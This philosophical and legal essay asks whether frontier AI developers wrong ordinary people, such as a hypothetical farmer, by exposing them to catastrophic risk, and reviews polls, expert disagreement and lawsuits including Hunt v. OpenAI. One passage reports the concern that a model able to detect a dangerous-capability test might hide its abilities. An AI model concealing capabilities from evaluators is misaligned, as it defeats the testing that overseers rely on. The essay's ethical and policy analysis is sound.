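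It is harder to say which option the farmer loses. Oberdiek's trap makes one path unsafe, so the walker ought to take another. If a rogue AI would kill people wherever they were, the farmer, like the patient with a sponge inside him, has no safer option than planting his potatoes.

Oberdiek's account fits smaller AI dangers better. If AI-assisted hackers made online banking unsafe in a town, residents would have good reason to stop using it, and they would lose a useful service even if nobody robbed them.

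On an account based on security, the risk can harm the farmer even if he has no choices. The account also fits AI better than Russian roulette, because the danger from AI lasts for years instead of a second. But it still implies that the harm is small. Bao's heart gave her a 97% chance of dying within ten years, and in hindsight those years seemed less bad for her than a year of back pain would have been. If the harm is proportional to the risk, the farmer's 10% risk is less bad for him than about five and a half weeks of back pain.

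Eight billion people would each suffer that small harm, which could add up to roughly 800 million years of back pain. But a 10% chance of killing them all also means 800 million expected deaths. Anyone who doesn't think those deaths are reason enough to stop frontier AI development is unlikely to be persuaded by the back pain.

### Promises the companies make to themselves

The farmer's complaint seems more serious if it is about power. A few companies in another country decide what risk he runs, and he can neither leave nor object. On Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, this looks like domination unless the companies are under suitable control.

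The companies do limit themselves. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and it held back one large training run until 28 August, when it had stricter security requirements in place. These decisions presumably delayed its work and cost it money, and they may have made people safer. But OpenAI wrote the rules, judged whether Astra had crossed the threshold, decided when to restart and concluded that its safeguards were good enough. A republican would compare these limits to a kindly master's promise not to use the whip, because OpenAI, like the master, can change its mind.

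Häggström doubts that even a company that meant the promise could keep it. The companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but a model that can detect a test might hide what it can do. The tests therefore depend on the model not hiding its abilities, which is one of the things they were supposed to check. He notes that OpenAI's 2025 rules list this sort of concealment among the abilities the company was still learning how to test for.

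Outside control has also been weak. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as slow to respond to AI, comparing them to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

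Binding American laws would reduce the companies' power over Americans, who could vote for stricter ones. The farmer would then depend on American voters and regulators instead of company boards, and only an international arrangement would give him a say. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, and observes that existing efforts address issues such as privacy and consumer safety piecemeal.

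Domination describes the decision to run the risk better than it describes the catastrophe. A master can choose whether to interfere, but many people fear AI because its developers might lose the ability to choose. And even if an elected world assembly approved the risk, the farmer could be in just as much danger, as with the imagined residents' panel in Chandler.

Placani's account doesn't obviously apply, because she confines her argument to people who are trying to bring about the risked harm, and AI developers aren't trying to cause a catastrophe. Kumar's account applies more easily, because it depends on whether developers are following rules that everyone affected could accept. The farmer could reasonably reject a rule that lets any company risk his life whenever it trusts itself more than its competitors, but he could hardly reject one that allows research with a negligible chance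 of killing him, since almost everything carries that chance. So on Kumar's account, the farmer has a complaint only if the danger is more than negligible.

### Who is afraid

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computers and 65% for AI eliminating many jobs.

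These figures don't measure how many people the fear has harmed. The people it harms are those who lie awake or give up plans they would otherwise have enjoyed, and someone can report concern in a survey without doing either. Half of those in the Ipsos poll also thought AI was good for them personally.

People's worry about AI also doesn't match their exposure to its risks. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. A rogue AI would threaten both groups, so the difference must come from what people have heard and whom they believe. If fear were the only harm, AI companies would have harmed many liberals but not the people who face the same risk without having heard of it.

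AI companies can't easily deny responsibility for the fear, because they issue many of the warnings themselves. The officials in Kallinge weren't to blame for worrying people about the water, since somebody else had polluted it. But if the danger from AI is real, the companies warning about it helped to create it. If the warnings are a "hoax", as Trump has called them, any executives who knowingly exaggerated the danger frightened people for nothing. Companies would still be right to give sincere and accurate warnings, because people have good reason to want them.

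In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People who want AI development slowed haven't agreed to its present pace, though they also haven't demanded an end to it.

### If only materialized harm counts

On the view that Perry, Rowe and Bowen share, the farmer is harmed only if a catastrophe reaches him. Bowen could still say that the developers wrong the farmer if things could easily have gone much worse for him. But it is much less clear how close an AI catastrophe is than how close the sleeper came to being shot, so on this view the farmer's complaint depends on a question that experts dispute.

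Hurd would deny that he has any complaint yet. The developers might be culpable for risking his life, but they would wrong him only if they killed or injured him. This is awkward when everyone is at risk, because if everyone died, nobody would be left to complain, apologize or pay compensation. On her view, governments could still act before a catastrophe, but the claim that developers already wrong everyone would be false until one happened.

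Ordinary law can often be applied after an injury because the person who caused it, or an insurer, can pay for it then. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to cover. McCarthy's guarantee of future compensation would therefore be worth little to the farmer, and nothing if humanity went extinct. This is a good reason for prevention whether or not the farmer has lost anything so far.

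### Nobody knows the odds

A developer might answer that he can't be wronging people by exposing them to a risk that may not exist. The Manhattan Project physicists faced this question before they tested the first nuclear bomb in July 1945. Some had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that three of the physicists studied the possibility and concluded that it was very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and we now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited.

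The test was like firing Rowe's gun, loaded with a blank, at everyone alive. If risk-harm requires a real danger, the possibility of ignition caused none, because the atmosphere was never going to ignite. But the physicists didn't know that, and whether they wronged anyone depends on what their evidence supported. If it left only a minute chance of ignition, they probably didn't. If it left a chance of one in a hundred, they would have seriously wronged the two billion people whose lives they risked, and learning later that the atmosphere had been safe all along would hardly excuse them.

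For AI too, if the evidence-relative probability is what matters, disagreement among experts is part of the evidence. Suppose half of well-informed people put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and half at zero, and we have no reason to trust either group more. It would be unreasonable to act as though the chance were zero, and about 5% would be a better guess. Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, as drug companies do with a new drug. That seems fair, at least when the possible loss is this large.

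Some developers are less to blame because the size of the risk is disputed. A developer who has examined the evidence carefully and reasonably concluded that the risk is negligible hasn't *knowingly* endangered anyone. That defence isn't available to a developer who carries on despite thinking the chance of disaster is 25%, even if that estimate turns out to be far too high.

### Small shares and shared danger

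Each company might say its own contribution to the risk is tiny. Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he called his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against allowing 2% for each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Suppose instead that the 2% covers all 35 releases together. Each release could then carry about a 1 in 1,700 chance of catastrophe. Few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing, and with eight billion people at risk, they amount to about 4.6 million expected deaths per release. Häggström is wary of multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses, because the method can lead to absurd conclusions, but 1 in 1,700 is not that small.

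A company might instead say that it adds no risk, because a competitor would build the same model a few months later. That may be true of each company individually, in which case, on a strictly counterfactual view, none of the five has raised the farmer's risk by much, even though together they created all of it. The same reasoning would excuse every member of a firing squad, since the prisoner would have died without any one member's shot. It is more sensible to say that the companies expose him together, and that each owes him a serious effort to get the others to stop. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk of SpaceX all voiced support for an industrywide slowdown in the autumn of 2026, so they apparently don't think joint restraint is impossible.

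The developers would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, which is decent evidence that they don't want one. That makes them more like careless drivers than would-be murderers. But sharing the risk does little to answer the farmer's complaint, because the taxi driver would also have died in the canal and still needed his passengers' permission to jump the bridge.

Shared exposure matters more when people impose similar risks on each other and all benefit, as most drivers do. The farmer does nothing that could kill Altman. He may eventually benefit from AI, perhaps through better medicine, but he owns no shares in Anthropic, which CBS News reports could be worth more than $1 trillion.

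### Hunt v. OpenAI

The farmer would have little chance in an American federal court, and an ordinary American would do little better. Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who represented himself, sued in May 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted better safety measures. Among other things, he asked OpenAI to restore its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research.

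In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed Hunt's case for lack of standing. The order italicizes the hedges in his complaint, which said that jobs *could* disappear, AI *may* misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and tourism faces *potential* disruption. The court found that none of this was "certainly impending", as *Clapper* requires. Hunt also hadn't shown that the dangers would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii, and his expertise in AI safety gave him no personal stake. Finally, the court raised a legal version of the small-share objection. It couldn't see how an order against OpenAI would solve the problem, since other companies would still be free to offer similar systems.

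The judge let Hunt amend all but one of his claims. Most of the harms the judge quoted were economic or cultural, so a plaintiff might do better to allege that AI gives her a certain chance of dying. In *NRDC v. EPA*, a risk of skin cancer as low as 1 in 200,000 was enough for standing. But the judges in that case had numerical estimates and an organization with half a million members, so they could expect two to four members to get cancer. A citizen suing over AI would have to rely on experts' disputed guesses, and the same inference wouldn't work for extinction, which would kill all of a group's members or none. If she got into court, *TransUnion* suggests that she could seek an injunction but not damages for the exposure alone.

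Judges have also been reluctant to discuss the subject. The Hawaii court quoted a 2024 California decision, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, in which the judge reminded the plaintiffs that they were in a court of law, "not a town hall meeting". In April 2026, the judge in Musk's suit against his former partners at OpenAI told the lawyers that the computer scientist Stuart Russell couldn't testify about extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

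The nonprofits that sued in November 2026 avoided some of these difficulties. They named five developers instead of one, which makes it harder to argue that an order would change nothing. They sued in state court, where Article III doesn't apply, and asked for an injunction. One of their leaders, quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, wants a freeze to last until developers can control their systems and Americans get a voice in what happens to AI and a share of the results.

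California's Unfair Competition Law has its own requirement that private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about. An organization might meet it by showing that it had to spend money responding to the danger, the sort of expense Justice Alito refused to count in *Clapper*. A citizen who had only been in danger would not meet it.
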